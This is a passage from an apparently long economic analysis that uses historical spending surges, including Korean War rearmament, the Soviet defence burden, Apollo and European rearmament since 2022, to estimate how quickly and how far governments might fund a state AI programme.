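The government first restricted credit: it tightened the terms of government-backed mortgages in July 1950, limited consumer credit in September, and extended the mortgage rules to private lenders in October. These measures didn't stop the boom, and bank loans grew by $7.5 billion in the second half of the year. In January and February 1951 the Federal Reserve made banks hold larger reserves. In March it reached an agreement with the Treasury that let it buy fewer government bonds, so it no longer had to keep the Treasury's borrowing as cheap as in the Second World War.

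In late January 1951 the government also froze most prices and wages. Later that year it restricted the materials available for private construction and investment that had no defence purpose.

Congress raised personal and corporate income taxes in September 1950, added an excess profits tax at the turn of the year, and raised income taxes again in October 1951. Nitze later claimed that the administration had relied heavily on borrowing, but the federal government ran surpluses in 1950 and 1951, and its deficit in 1952 was only 0.7% of GNP.

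Prices stabilized in the spring of 1951, even though defence spending was climbing rapidly. Hickman gives most of the credit to consumers, who had already bought what they needed and started to save more. Higher taxes helped by slowing the growth of their incomes. He thinks consumers might not have held back if the government had borrowed more or left private investment uncontrolled.

An AI surge could follow the same sequence. Once a government convincingly announces that it will buy enormous numbers of chips and transformers, companies have a reason to order their own before supplies run out. Prices could rise before the state has bought anything, so its budget would buy less than planned. Credit controls might do little to stop a few rich companies from stockpiling.

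### Taxes in Korea, debt in the Second World War

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of War Finance in the United States*, Ohanian (1997) reports that the government financed the Second World War mainly by issuing debt and the Korean War almost entirely through higher taxes. He attributes the change to Truman's preference for balanced budgets, which had also made Truman reluctant to accept NSC-68.

Ohanian ran counterfactual experiments that swapped the methods the government had used to pay for the Second World War and the Korean War. He found that output and welfare would have been much lower if the government had paid for the Second World War the way it paid for Korea.

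The usual explanation is that taxes on wages and profits discourage work and investment, and that the damage grows faster than the tax rate. Economists often approximate the damage as rising with the square of the rate. A government that pays for a short, expensive war entirely from current taxes needs very high rates for a few years. If it borrows, it can pay off the debt later with a smaller tax increase over a longer period.

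Ohanian's result is therefore a strong argument against paying for a surge of 40% of GDP entirely through tax. It doesn't show that Truman was wrong to do so for a surge of 8 or 9 percentage points, which needed much smaller tax increases and took place when prices were already rising. Borrowing makes sense for a temporary cost, but officials in 1950 expected the higher military budget to last for years, and borrowing to pay for a permanent increase only postpones the taxes. Officials planning an AI programme would have to decide whether the higher spending was temporary or permanent.

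### Why spending didn't return to its old level

After the fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, the defence budget fell but stayed far above its level before the war. President Eisenhower's January 1957 budget put national security spending for the next fiscal year at $43.4 billion, nearly three times what forecasters had expected before the invasion. Defence spending was roughly a tenth of GDP in the late 1950s, about twice its share in early 1950.

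Peace in Korea could save only the few billion dollars a year that the fighting had cost. The larger programme was a response to the Soviet Union, which remained a threat. The United States had also taken on commitments that were hard to reverse, such as stationing troops in Europe and arming its allies. It had to pay, train and re-equip the larger forces it had built.

Technology also pushed up the cost. Eisenhower hoped to save money by cutting troop numbers and relying more on nuclear weapons. But in August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb, and by October *Business Week* had concluded that hopes of "more arms for less money" were over. By the mid-1950s, the Pentagon was spending its savings from troop cuts on more expensive aircraft, missiles and electronics.

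Officials had foreseen this plateau. In August 1950 Louis Johnson said that the defence budget would level off at about $25 billion in 1955, and a month later the Pentagon was expecting $50 billion a year. Actual spending fell between the two. Apollo spending had no comparable plateau, because NASA had less to do once it had built its rockets and launch sites, and no rival could undo a Moon landing. AI spending would probably look more like defence spending, because chips become outdated within a few years and a state that wanted to stay ahead would have to keep replacing them.

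### Is this the best benchmark for an AI surge?

The main argument for using Korea as a benchmark is that it shows what a frightened democracy will do when its economy is already busy. The United States raised defence spending by 8 or 9 percentage points of output in two to three years without ending civilian car production or rationing food. The rest of the economy grew by 11% in current dollars between 1950 and 1952, but consumer prices rose by about 10%. After inflation, civilian output was therefore roughly flat and the military took almost all of the growth, which is a real sacrifice but one a government can ask for and survive.

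Hickman compares the scale of the build-up with that of 1940 and 1941, when the United States was still neutral. Defence took almost the same share of output in 1951 as in 1941. Korea is the better guide to how painful that share would be now, because in 1941 the government could still hire the unemployed.

The strongest reason for caution is that Americans were fighting and dying in Korea, and many people feared a third world war. Hickman thinks the mobilization would have had very different effects without the fighting. Truman's refusal to spend more after the Soviet bomb test also suggests that the fighting mattered. An AI race without an attack might produce increases closer to the modest ones officials were discussing in May 1950.

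The United States was also unusually well prepared to rearm. It had demobilized only five years earlier, so it still had aircraft and tank designs, engineers who had built them, and many trained veterans. Officials had recent experience controlling prices and allocating scarce materials. Much of the money went on soldiers' pay, food and ordinary equipment, which a government can expand quickly. A state AI programme could also draw on a large existing industry, but that industry would already be working at full capacity for private customers, and only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips.

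Finally, the 14% covers the entire military, including forces the country already had. Even the gain of 8 or 9 points was spread across thousands of projects, and no single technology received more than a fraction of it. The Korean figures are best read as the total new spending that a rich democracy might mobilize within three years of a serious attack, and AI would share that total with missiles, ships and soldiers. They are a much weaker guide to what a peacetime government would spend if it merely learned that its rival was ahead.

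## The Soviet Union: a high defence burden held for decades

The United States spent about 14% of its output on defence in 1952 and 1953. The Soviet Union probably spent a similar share for more than twenty years, mostly in peacetime, although it was a much poorer country. Its record is the best evidence of how large a military budget a state can sustain. But the Soviet government hid the true figures, and estimates for 1980 range from under 3% to nearly 25% of GNP.

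### Rearmament in the 1930s

The Soviet Union began to rearm quickly in 1931, slowed for a few years, then sped up again in 1936. *The Soviet military-economic effort during the second five-year plan (1933-1937)* (Harrison and Davies, 1997) gives the defence burden for three years, using estimates by the economist Abram Bergson.

| Year | Share of GNP, current prices | Share of GNP, 1937 prices | Share of state budget |
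|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| 1937 | 6.2% | 7.9% | 16.5% |
| 1940 | 13.0% | 17.3% | 32.6% |

The two GNP columns differ because weapons became cheaper relative to other goods during the 1930s, so the volume of defence goods grew faster than the burden of producing them. Current prices measure that burden better, and by that measure the Soviet Union spent about 13% of its output on defence in 1940. The 17% in the earlier comparison of wartime economies uses 1937 prices.

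From 1937 to 1940 the Soviet defence share rose by 6.8 percentage points, with a ramp factor of 1.3. The United States added 8 or 9 points in the three years after North Korea's invasion, even though Truman had far less control over factories and workers than Stalin did.

The Soviet military could not always get the weapons it had budgeted for. In 1935 the aircraft industry was struggling to introduce new models while changing its production methods. By the end of October it had delivered only 859 of the 1,334 aircraft due by then, and the military spent 70% of its equipment budget that year.

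The government also lied about its defence spending. To influence disarmament talks in Geneva, it published a figure of 1,421 million roubles for 1933, when the true figure was 4,299 million. It returned to fairly truthful accounts in 1936.

### The range of estimates after 1950

The trend in Soviet defence spending during the 1950s is clearer than its level. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, recalls that the Agency's estimates showed spending falling after Stalin died in 1953, as his successors sent millions of soldiers home. By the early 1960s, spending was accelerating again.

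The table gives estimates for later years as a percentage of GNP. The 1967 figure is an American estimate in a NATO paper, and the British estimate comes from Hansard (1976), the record of Parliament. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) collects the figures for 1980, and *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports those for 1989.

| Period | Soviet government | CIA | Others |
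|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | – | – | about 9% |
| Early to mid-1970s | – | under 8%, revised to 11–13% | 11–12% (British government) |
| 1980 | 2.8% | 15% | 8–17%, and 22–25% from one doubtful document |
| 1989 | 3%, then 9% | 15–17% | 23–25% (Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group) |

The figure of about 9% for 1967 predates the CIA's large 1976 revision of its estimates, so it is probably too low. In the mid-1980s the CIA put the defence burden at about 14% and thought it had stayed roughly constant since 1965.

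### A false budget and a count of weapons

Throughout the 1970s, the published defence budget stayed between 17 and 18 billion roubles a year, even though the economy grew and the armed forces bought thousands of new weapons. Former Soviet officials later explained that the defence heading covered mainly the forces' running costs, and that the government paid for weapons and military research under the heading for the civilian economy. It did this to look restrained while it proposed arms cuts to the West. Very few Soviet leaders knew the real total, and even some members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, did not know it.

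The CIA ignored the published figure and built its own estimate in four steps:

1. Estimate from intelligence how many missiles, tanks, soldiers and other items the Soviet Union bought or maintained that year.
2. Multiply each quantity by what the item would cost in the United States.
3. Convert the results to roubles, using actual Soviet prices where analysts knew them and estimated exchange ratios where they didn't.
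4. Add everything up and divide by the Agency's estimate of Soviet GNP.

The third step was the weakest, because the CIA could count missiles much more easily than it could find out what Soviet factories charged for them. Before the revision, the CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending* put military and space spending at about 28 billion roubles in 1974, and the cost of reproducing the same programmes in the United States at more than $100 billion, which made Soviet arms factories look remarkably efficient.

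In May 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1975 from 34 billion roubles to between 55 and 60 billion. This was an increase of 62% to 76%, although people often say that the CIA doubled its figure. Its estimate of the defence burden rose from under 8% of GNP to between 11% and 13%.

About 90% of the increase in the CIA's estimate came from new information about prices and costs. The Soviet Union was paying much more than analysts had thought for the same forces. Similarly, an outsider who counted a rival's AI chips correctly could still badly misjudge the economic burden of its AI programme.

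### The critics who wanted higher figures

Many in Washington had already concluded that the CIA's figures were too low. A memo in the files of the US Department of Defense (1975) described 10% to 20% of GNP as much more likely than the CIA's 6% to 8%. Daniel Graham, the departing head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told Congress that the true share had been 15% all along.

William Lee, a former CIA employee, and the economist Steven Rosefielde continued to criticise the CIA's estimates of Soviet defence spending after 1976. They argued that the CIA's list of items was incomplete and that the agency mistook improvements in weapons for inflation, which made the Soviet build-up look slower than it was. Both accused the agency of going along with Soviet disinformation.

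Lee estimated Soviet weapons production by taking the output of the machinery industry and subtracting everything that civilian users appeared to buy. The method was clever, but a small error in the output figure could cause a much larger error in the weapons estimate. Suppose output is estimated at 100 units and civilians take 80, which leaves 20 for the military. If output is actually 105, the military gets 25, so correcting the output figure by 5% raises the weapons estimate by 25%.

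Despite the bad feeling between them, the CIA and Lee ended up with similar estimates of Soviet defence spending. For 1980, the CIA estimated 94 billion roubles and Lee estimated 93 to 106 billion. Noel Firth and James Noren, two of the CIA's defenders, gave its account of the dispute in *Soviet defense spending* (1998).

The CIA later made the opposite mistake, overstating the growth of Soviet defence spending. Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing in the mid-1970s, but according to Noren the Agency kept reporting that total defence spending was rising by 4% to 5% a year. It corrected this only in 1983, despite resistance from its own senior officials and the Pentagon, while President Reagan was expanding the American military.

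The highest estimates of the Soviet defence burden have the weakest support. Harrison analysed a photocopied thirteen-page report that put defence spending in 1980 at 166 billion roubles. A party official named Konoplev apparently signed it in January 1981. After removing construction, pensions and rent for foreign bases, Harrison got 22% to 25% of GNP. But nobody knows where the photocopy came from, and its numbers are suspiciously neat. For example, upkeep of the armed forces is exactly 40% of the five-year total. Harrison scored the report's authenticity at 21 out of 40 and suspended judgement. Checking it would be difficult, because the military's post-1941 records were still largely closed when Harrison (2001) described the archives.

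Subsidised weapons prices help explain why the 9% that Gorbachev admitted in 1989 was lower than the CIA's figures. Estimates by the economist Dmitri Steinberg imply that weapons for which the military paid 34 billion roubles in 1988 cost 79 billion to produce, or 2.3 times as much. Applying that multiple to weapons purchases in 1989 raises total defence spending from 77 billion roubles to about 123 billion, or roughly 13% of GNP. This rough calculation suggests a burden of 13% to 17% in the 1980s.

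Soldiers' pay and upkeep have no close equivalent in an AI programme, so spending on weapons and research is a better benchmark. It was about 5% of GNP in 1989 at official prices, and about 10% after the same correction for subsidies.

### The same forces in dollars and in roubles

Analysts in the 1970s puzzled over what the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* called the GNP paradox. The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one, and Soviet military programmes were at least as large as American ones, yet the two countries seemed to spend roughly the same share of GNP on defence.

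Most of the answer is prices. In this invented example, a soldier costs $20,000 a year in the United States but only 2,000 roubles in the Soviet Union, where conscripts earn almost nothing. A tank costs $1 million in the United States and 1 million roubles in the Soviet Union.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 4 million | 2 million |
| Tanks bought | 20,000 | 30,000 |
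| Total at American prices | $100 billion | $70 billion |
| Total at Soviet prices | 28 billion roubles | 34 billion roubles |

The Soviet forces are 43% larger than the American forces when valued in dollars and 18% smaller when valued in roubles. Each country uses more of what is cheap at home, so its forces look larger when valued at the other country's prices.

Now suppose that American GNP is $1,000 billion and Soviet GNP is 350 billion roubles, worth $500 billion at American prices. Measured in its own currency, the United States spends 7% of its GNP on defence and the Soviet Union 8%. The Soviet Union can then maintain forces worth 43% more than America's when valued in dollars, with half the GNP and nearly the same burden. Valuing both Soviet defence and Soviet GNP in dollars would raise the burden to 20%, which overstates the share of output that Soviet citizens gave up.

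The real figures followed the same pattern. The NATO paper put Soviet military spending in 1967 at about 80% of the American level in American prices, although Soviet GNP was only about 45% of the American level. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put Soviet spending about a third above American spending by 1976. Such comparisons give some indication of the size of the forces, but an analyst should use roubles to measure the burden.

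The same problem affects estimates of Russian defence spending today. The United States outspends Russia about ten to one at market exchange rates, but only about four to one after adjusting for purchasing power, according to War on the Rocks, a site on military affairs.

### How planners put the military first

In a command economy, the government decides what factories make and who receives it. Soviet planners set targets for steel, cloth, machinery and thousands of other products. Harrison explains that the budget determined whether soldiers or civilians got the many products that both could use. The armed forces and investment projects had fixed claims, and households got whatever was left. A larger defence budget therefore reduced household consumption without a new tax or a vote.

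Military plants also had first claim on good materials, and military inspectors could reject faulty goods that a civilian customer would have had to accept. According to CIA studies from the 1950s, which Noren summarizes, the high-priority electrical equipment industry generally had the staff and materials it needed and fairly modern machinery, while the lower-priority tyre industry made tyres that were scarce and of poor quality.

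The state could not direct scientists as easily as it directed steel, so it offered them better living conditions. It built closed cities for nuclear weapons work, which were left off public maps and required outsiders to have a permit to enter. Residents put up with secrecy and travel limits in return for better-stocked shops and better housing than most Soviet citizens had.

Top priority worked only because most of the economy didn't have it. If planners had given it to every industry, factories would have had to wait in the same queue as before.

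### The bomb and the space race

After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, in charge of a special committee to build a Soviet bomb. The war had wrecked much of the country, and food was so short that many people starved in 1946 and 1947. The project's leaders still got the scientists, metal and electricity they asked for. Prisoners built many of the project's sites. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

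The total cost of the Soviet atomic bomb project is hard to establish because the budget was secret and prisoners did much of the work. But the Soviet economy was perhaps a third the size of the American one, so a project as large as the Manhattan Project would have taken about 1.2% of Soviet output in its peak year, compared with 0.4% of American output. Even a poor state can afford that if it is its leaders' top priority.

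The Soviet project was also easier in one important way, because American scientists had shown that a bomb was possible and spies had supplied a design that the first Soviet bomb closely copied. A state trying to catch up in AI might save money in the same way, but one that wants to lead has to pay for its own failed attempts.

By concentrating its resources, the Soviet Union could match the United States in a few priority fields, but it couldn't afford to do so in all of them, as the space programme shows. The rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was a modified intercontinental missile, so the military had already paid for most of its development. A Moon landing needed a much larger rocket with no obvious military use. Soviet leaders didn't approve a landing until 1964, three years after Kennedy had committed the United States to one, and rival designers then fought over the money. The rocket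 built for the landing, the N1, failed on all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972.

### What the burden cost

Soviet households most obviously bore the burden of defence spending. According to Noren, faster growth in defence spending left the economy overcommitted in the early 1960s. In 1962 the government raised meat prices by 30%, postponed a promised tax cut and reduced housing construction. If defence took 15% of output in later decades and household consumption took half, moving 10 percentage points of output from defence to households would have raised consumption by a fifth.

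Civilian technology suffered too, because the arms industry took many of the best engineers. A CIA study of Soviet industry in 1964 listed this as one possible reason productivity growth had dropped from nearly 5% a year in the late 1950s to about 2%. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was buying large amounts of Western machinery to make its factories more productive.

The burden's effect on long-run growth is less certain. A state that pays for its weapons by cutting consumption makes people poorer, but the economy can keep growing at the same rate. If it cuts investment instead, growth should slow for a while and then recover. Harrison notes that studies of peacetime military spending in many countries have found only weak links with growth, some positive and some negative. A 1966 CIA analysis estimated that cutting Soviet military spending by 13% would do little for growth and rather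 more for consumers.

Other economists think the Soviet economy was less able to adapt than these studies assume. If Soviet managers found it hard to replace workers with machines, they needed ever more investment to keep output growing, and a constant defence share would have done more harm each year. This is plausible, though it makes defence one of several problems.

Defence spending made Soviet citizens poorer and probably made the economy less productive, but there is little evidence that it caused the Soviet collapse. Those who blame the arms race argue that the Soviet Union had to match rising American spending from a slower-growing economy, until it could no longer also feed its people and replace its machines. Harrison objects that states rarely face such sharp limits. The timing is also wrong, because Gorbachev scaled back his military aims in the late 1980s and the economy still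 began to collapse in 1990.

In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) doubts that foreign threats explain much of the Soviet military build-up. He attributes it to the leaders' own priorities and to a decision-making process that preserved them even as economic growth slowed. For similar reasons, a large state AI programme could continue long after the alarm that prompted it has faded.

### How far the comparison applies to China

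China's government shares some of the features that let the Soviet Union sustain its defence burden. A single party can hold to a priority for decades without facing an election, and it can keep much of its spending secret. Outsiders measuring a surge in Chinese AI spending will therefore face the same problems as those who measured Soviet defence spending. A published budget may leave out research and subsidies, and their estimates will depend on whether they convert yuan at market exchange rates or by purchasing power.

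But China today is a market economy, and its planners can't just order factories to hand over their output. The state can subsidize companies, lend to them at low rates and pressure their owners, but those companies have other customers, and their engineers can change jobs. This makes a Soviet-style burden harder to impose. The state also gets more for its money, because competing firms have reasons to cut costs that Soviet arms factories lacked.

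China's defence burden is much lower as well. Its official budget is a little over 1% of GDP, and outside estimates are often around 2%. The Soviet Union in 1980 had little left to mobilize, whereas China could raise military spending by 5 percentage points of GDP and still be far below the Soviet level. China also invests about 40% of GDP, an unusually high share, so it could pay for part of a surge by building fewer flats and railways instead of cutting consumption.

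The Soviet record shows that an authoritarian state can survive a defence burden of about 15% for decades, but it doesn't show that China's leaders would choose to bear one. They have kept military spending low relative to the economy for a generation and have relied heavily on rising living standards for public support. For China, the Soviet figure is better used as an upper limit than as a forecast.

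## How long it takes from a shock to peak spending

Governments usually came close to their peak rate of spending within four years of deciding on a surge, and sometimes within one. The time from the shock to the decision varied much more, from a few days to more than three years. A forecast about AI therefore needs to estimate both how long a government would take to decide and how long it would then take to spend the money.

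### Where the time goes

A spending surge has six stages: a shock, a political decision, an appropriation, contracts, outlays and the peak. Politics determines how long the decision takes, and a shock may never lead to one.

Legislatures can vote money quickly when they are alarmed. After the battleship *Maine* sank in Havana harbour in February 1898, the House of Representatives took about three weeks to vote $50 million for defence, according to the press reports that Ramey collected. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917. The Army and Navy had originally expected to need $0.8 billion for the coming fiscal year, but by December Congress had given them $9.1 billion.

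Contracts take longer, especially if nobody has designed the product yet. Outlays then depend on how long the goods take to make. The Navy needed about five years to finish the three battleships that Congress authorized in 1890. Long production times also keep spending high after a legislature has changed its mind. In 1977 President Carter trimmed the defence budget, but officials still expected outlays to rise by about 14% the following year, because the Pentagon was paying for programmes that Congress had approved years earlier.

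Some of these stages can overlap. Officials can draw up plans before the shock, as Nitze's team did before the Korean War, and a government can build factories before it knows whether the product works. The wait between signing a contract and receiving a finished ship or data centre is much harder to shorten.

The table gives the dates for the four main American cases. The contract dates are approximate, since each surge involved many contracts.

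| Stage | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Second World War | Korean War rearmament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | Sputnik, October 1957; Gagarin, April 1961 | Fall of France, June 1940 | North Korea's invasion, June 1950 |
| Decision | Tentative January 1942, final December 1942 | May 1961 | Summer 1940 | July to December 1950 |
| Appropriation | Diverted funds from 1942, then $800 million in 1944 | From summer 1961 | From summer 1940 | From September 1950 |
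| Large contracts | Second half of 1942 | Second half of 1961 | Second half of 1940 | Late 1950 |
| Outlays climb | Early 1943 | Fiscal 1962 | 1941 | End of 1950 |
| Close to peak rate | November 1943 | Fiscal 1964 | 1943 | 1952 |
| Peak year | 1944 | Fiscal 1966 (all of NASA) | 1944 | 1953 |

After the decision to proceed, spending took about one year to get near its peak for the Manhattan Project (counting from the final approval), two years for the Korean War, and three for Apollo and the Second World War. These times are surprisingly close for surges of such different sizes.

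### Energy research after the 1973 oil embargo

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States, and fuel prices rose sharply. Congress merged the government's energy programmes into a new research agency in 1974. President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", and in 1977 Congress merged the research agency with about 50 other offices to form the Department of Energy.

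Government spending on energy research peaked at about 0.1% of GDP in 1980, seven years after the 1973 oil embargo, according to the Congressional Research Service. It rose by less than 0.1 percentage points as a share of GDP because the government was already funding nuclear research before the embargo.

The Service dates the energy programme's peak funding to 1975 to 1980, so the peak began within about two years of the embargo. The programme then cost about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as the Service's average for Apollo, but this was a smaller share of what was by then a much larger economy.

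The reason for the programme also weakened. Oil prices had fallen markedly by 1986, when the government closed its Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which it had set up to support projects too risky for private companies. An AI programme justified mainly by its economic benefits could similarly lose support if those benefits were slow to appear.

### The American build-up around 1980

This build-up began under Carter, though people usually associate it with Ronald Reagan. In 1977 Carter promised NATO that the United States would raise defence spending by 3% a year after inflation. In December 1979, before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, he promised a larger increase for fiscal 1981.

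Ramey estimates that expected defence spending rose, in present value, by $169 billion in the first quarter of 1980 and by $75 billion in the first quarter of 1981, when Reagan announced his own plan. More than two-thirds of this combined increase came while Carter was still president. The 1980 figure assumes that people believed Carter's promises for the next five years, which is a generous assumption because he was facing an election.

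US defence spending rose from about 4.5% of GDP in fiscal 1979 to a peak of 6.0% in fiscal 1986, according to American budget tables. The peak came seven years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the share had already reached 5.9% by fiscal 1983, less than four years after the invasion. In January 1980, *Business Week* had predicted that spending would not peak until the mid-1980s because major strategic weapons take so long to build.

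Recession explains part of the early rise in defence spending as a share of GDP, since the share can go up when the economy shrinks. AEI, an American think tank, gives the example of Japan in 2020, when defence spending fell by 1.2% but its share of GDP rose from 0.99% to 1.02%. Most of the American increase came from higher spending, as defence outlays grew by 11.5% after inflation in fiscal 1982 and 8.6% in fiscal 1983.

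The peak year here is the one in which spending was highest as a share of GDP. Apollo's peak was instead the year of highest spending in dollars. That rule would put the peak here three years later, in fiscal 1989, when spending was about 5.5% of GDP, and make the surge look smaller. It works badly for a permanent budget, which rises with inflation, though it suits a programme that ends.

### European defence since 2022

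Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. NATO's European members and Canada increased defence spending after both events, but much faster after the second. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) reports that their spending grew by 33% after inflation between 2014 and 2022, and by 54% between 2022 and 2025. These increases average 3.6% and 15.5% a year.

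Defence spending rose from 1.40% of these countries' combined GDP in 2014 to 1.99% in 2024, according to Euronews (2025), and to 2.33% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, gives NATO's estimate of 2.53% for 2026. CSIS's growth rate implies a share of about 1.6% in 2022, if these economies grew by around 4% over the next three years. The share therefore rises by about 0.9 percentage points in the four years to 2026, and the peak is still to come.

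Countries near Russia have raised defence spending much more. Lithuania spent about 2% of GDP on defence in 2021 and expects to spend 5.33% in 2026. Ten allies will spend only slightly more than 2%.

Money can take years to get from an announcement to a supplier, as it has in Germany. Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund to modernize the armed forces and promised to spend 2% of GDP on defence. *Der Finanzplan der Bundesregierung* (Scheuermeyer 2026), a study for the German state development bank KfW, puts the fund's borrowing at €17 billion in 2024 and €24 billion in 2025, with €26 billion planned for 2026 and €30 billion for 2027. Under that plan, borrowing would peak five years after Scholz announced the fund.

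The fund was also temporary, and the constitution still limited ordinary borrowing. In March 2025, parliament exempted most defence and security spending from that limit. ABC News' *Germany to raise defense spending to 3.5% of GDP in 2029* notes that Friedrich Merz's coalition pushed the change through before taking office. Scheuermeyer attributes the higher spending to both Russia and the American retreat from Europe, so Germany may have needed another shock before it committed to a much larger budget.

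Germany spent about 1.5% of GDP on defence in 2021, on NATO's figures, and 2.39% in 2025, according to DW. The federal government's medium-term budget plan, *Finanzplan des Bundes 2026 bis 2030* (2026), projects about 2.7% for 2026, which is 1.2 points above the 2021 share. A finance ministry letter published by Table.Briefings gives planned shares of 3.1% for 2027 and 3.7% for 2030. If Germany meets its plan, its share in 2030 will be 2.2 points above the 2021 level.

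Germany's defence ministry had expected a budget of about €152 billion in 2029, but the August 2026 plan gives it €163 billion. The Straits Times' *Germany cannot defend itself without new debt, says finance minister* reports that Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil told parliament in September that defending Germany without new debt would be "like flying to the moon without a rocket". The ministry may not be able to spend it all. Scheuermeyer notes that the federal government usually carries out only 70% to 90% of its planned investment.

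### The vaccine programme of 2020

The United States moved fastest of all in 2020, though on a small scale. On March 27, two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19, Congress passed a relief act that supplied about $10 billion for what became the vaccine programme. Trump announced the programme, Operation Warp Speed, seven weeks later, on May 15, according to WGCU (2021), a public broadcaster in Florida.

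Contracts followed within months. *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet from the US health department (HHS), lists about $1 billion for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on August 5. By the end of December, the government had obligated about $13 billion to six vaccine companies, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. That was roughly 0.06% of GDP. A Reuters report carried by Rappler puts the programme's total at more than $30 billion, so its spending as a share of GDP probably rose by about 0.1 percentage points and peaked in a year or less.

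The government saved time by overlapping stages that normally follow one another. It paid companies to prepare for mass production while they were still testing their vaccines, and some companies ran animal studies alongside human trials. Two vaccines received emergency authorization that December. Because of the haste, Pfizer's first contract, worth nearly $2 billion, didn't require the company to tell the government much about delays, so officials didn't know how many doses were coming.

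### What separates fast surges from slow ones

The years in this table run from the shock or decision to the year of the highest share, except for NASA and the Korean War rearmament, which use the year of the largest spending.

| Surge | Shock | Decision | Peak year | Share gain (points) | Years from shock | Years from decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1941 | 1942 | 1944 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 |
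| NASA | 1957 | 1961 | 1966 | 0.8 | 9 | 5 |
| Second World War | 1940 | 1940 | 1944 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Korean War rearmament | 1950 | 1950 | 1953 | about 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Energy research | 1973 | no single date | 1980 | under 0.1 | 7 | – |
| 1980s defence build-up | 1979 | 1980 | 1986 | 1.5 | 7 | 6 |
| European allies and Canada | 2022 | varies | not yet | 0.9 by 2026 | more than 4 | – |
| Germany | 2022 | 2022 | not yet | 1.2 by 2026 | more than 4 | more than 4 |
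| Vaccine programme | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 or 2021 | about 0.1 | up to 1 | up to 1 |

There are far too few cases to estimate any effect statistically. Four yes-or-no explanations give sixteen possible combinations, and the table has only nine rows. The rows aren't independent either, since the Manhattan Project was part of the Second World War and Germany is one of the European allies. Seven of the nine surges are American. The comparisons that follow can only describe what happened and suggest what to look for.

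An attack makes the biggest visible difference, mostly by making the surge larger and the decision faster. In 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 128 Americans, and President Wilson eventually proposed an extra $1 billion for defence over five years. In 1917, with the country at war, Congress gave the Army and Navy nine times as much for a single year. AEI counts only four periods in which the United States has spent more than 10% of GDP on defence, all during major wars. Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, spends more than 30%.

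But a threat can be enough if it is close. Lithuania has raised its defense spending by more than 3 percentage points of GDP in about four years without being attacked. In an AI race between the United States and China, the threat would not be physically close, so their governments might have to rely on intelligence reports and test results to persuade people of the danger.

Existing plans and institutions clearly helped spending rise quickly in the Korean War and Apollo, where officials had finished much of the preparation before the decisive shock. By contrast, American energy officials spent the first four years after the 1973 oil embargo going through two reorganizations. Plans and institutions don't guarantee speed, though. The Department of Defense had plenty of institutions in 1980, and its build-up still took six years to peak.

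An established industry matters more when its companies already know how to make what the state wants. The vaccine programme bought from companies that had laboratories and production lines, and NASA hired aircraft manufacturers that had engineers to spare. AI also has an established industry, but its companies are already busy.

The Congressional Research Service stresses the importance of a single goal. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one, while energy research was supposed to produce diverse energy sources, profitable technologies and a cleaner environment. A single goal may be important for a research programme, but rearmament during the Korean War and the Second World War had thousands of goals and still moved quickly.

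A single goal also doesn't help much if legislators doubt that it is achievable. In March 1983 Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which critics called "Star Wars". The goal was at least as simple as Apollo's, but Levin and Maas would say that the programme hadn't reached the "runway", the stage at which the path to a goal is clear enough for a massive effort to speed up its completion. Congress cut the $5.3 billion request for fiscal 1987 by about a third, leaving the programme with less than 0.1% of GDP.

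The four explanations account better for the wait before a decision than for the rise in spending afterwards. Once officials had a budget and something they knew how to buy, most of the completed surges neared their peak in one to four years, whether or not there had been an attack.

### When to start the clock

NASA's spending peaked about nine years after Sputnik but about five years after Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon, so confusing the two starting points would throw a forecast off by about four years.

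A forecast about AI should measure the time to peak spending from the date when a head of government asks the legislature for a specific large sum, or approves one in secret. That date is May 1961 for Apollo, July 1950 for the Korean War and December 1942 for the Manhattan Project. Such dates are easier to agree on than the date of a shock, because people tend to pick the shock after they know which alarm led to action. This can be misleading, as with the invasion of Afghanistan, which came after Carter had already promised to raise military spending.

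The forecaster should separately estimate how likely a shock is to produce such a request, and how soon. Measuring the time from shock to peak only in cases where spending surged makes governments look more responsive than they are, because it leaves out the shocks that led to little extra spending. Truman kept his budget ceiling after the Berlin blockade and lowered it after the Soviet bomb test. European defence budgets grew only slowly after Russia took Crimea.

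People have already compared several AI events to Sputnik. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, at the board game. China's government published a national AI plan sixteen months later. The timing suggests a connection, though Chinese officials had other reasons to want such a plan, and publishing a plan doesn't by itself commit any money.

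ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was a much larger shock to companies and investors. It set off a surge in private spending that required no government decision. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a reportedly much lower cost, and the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

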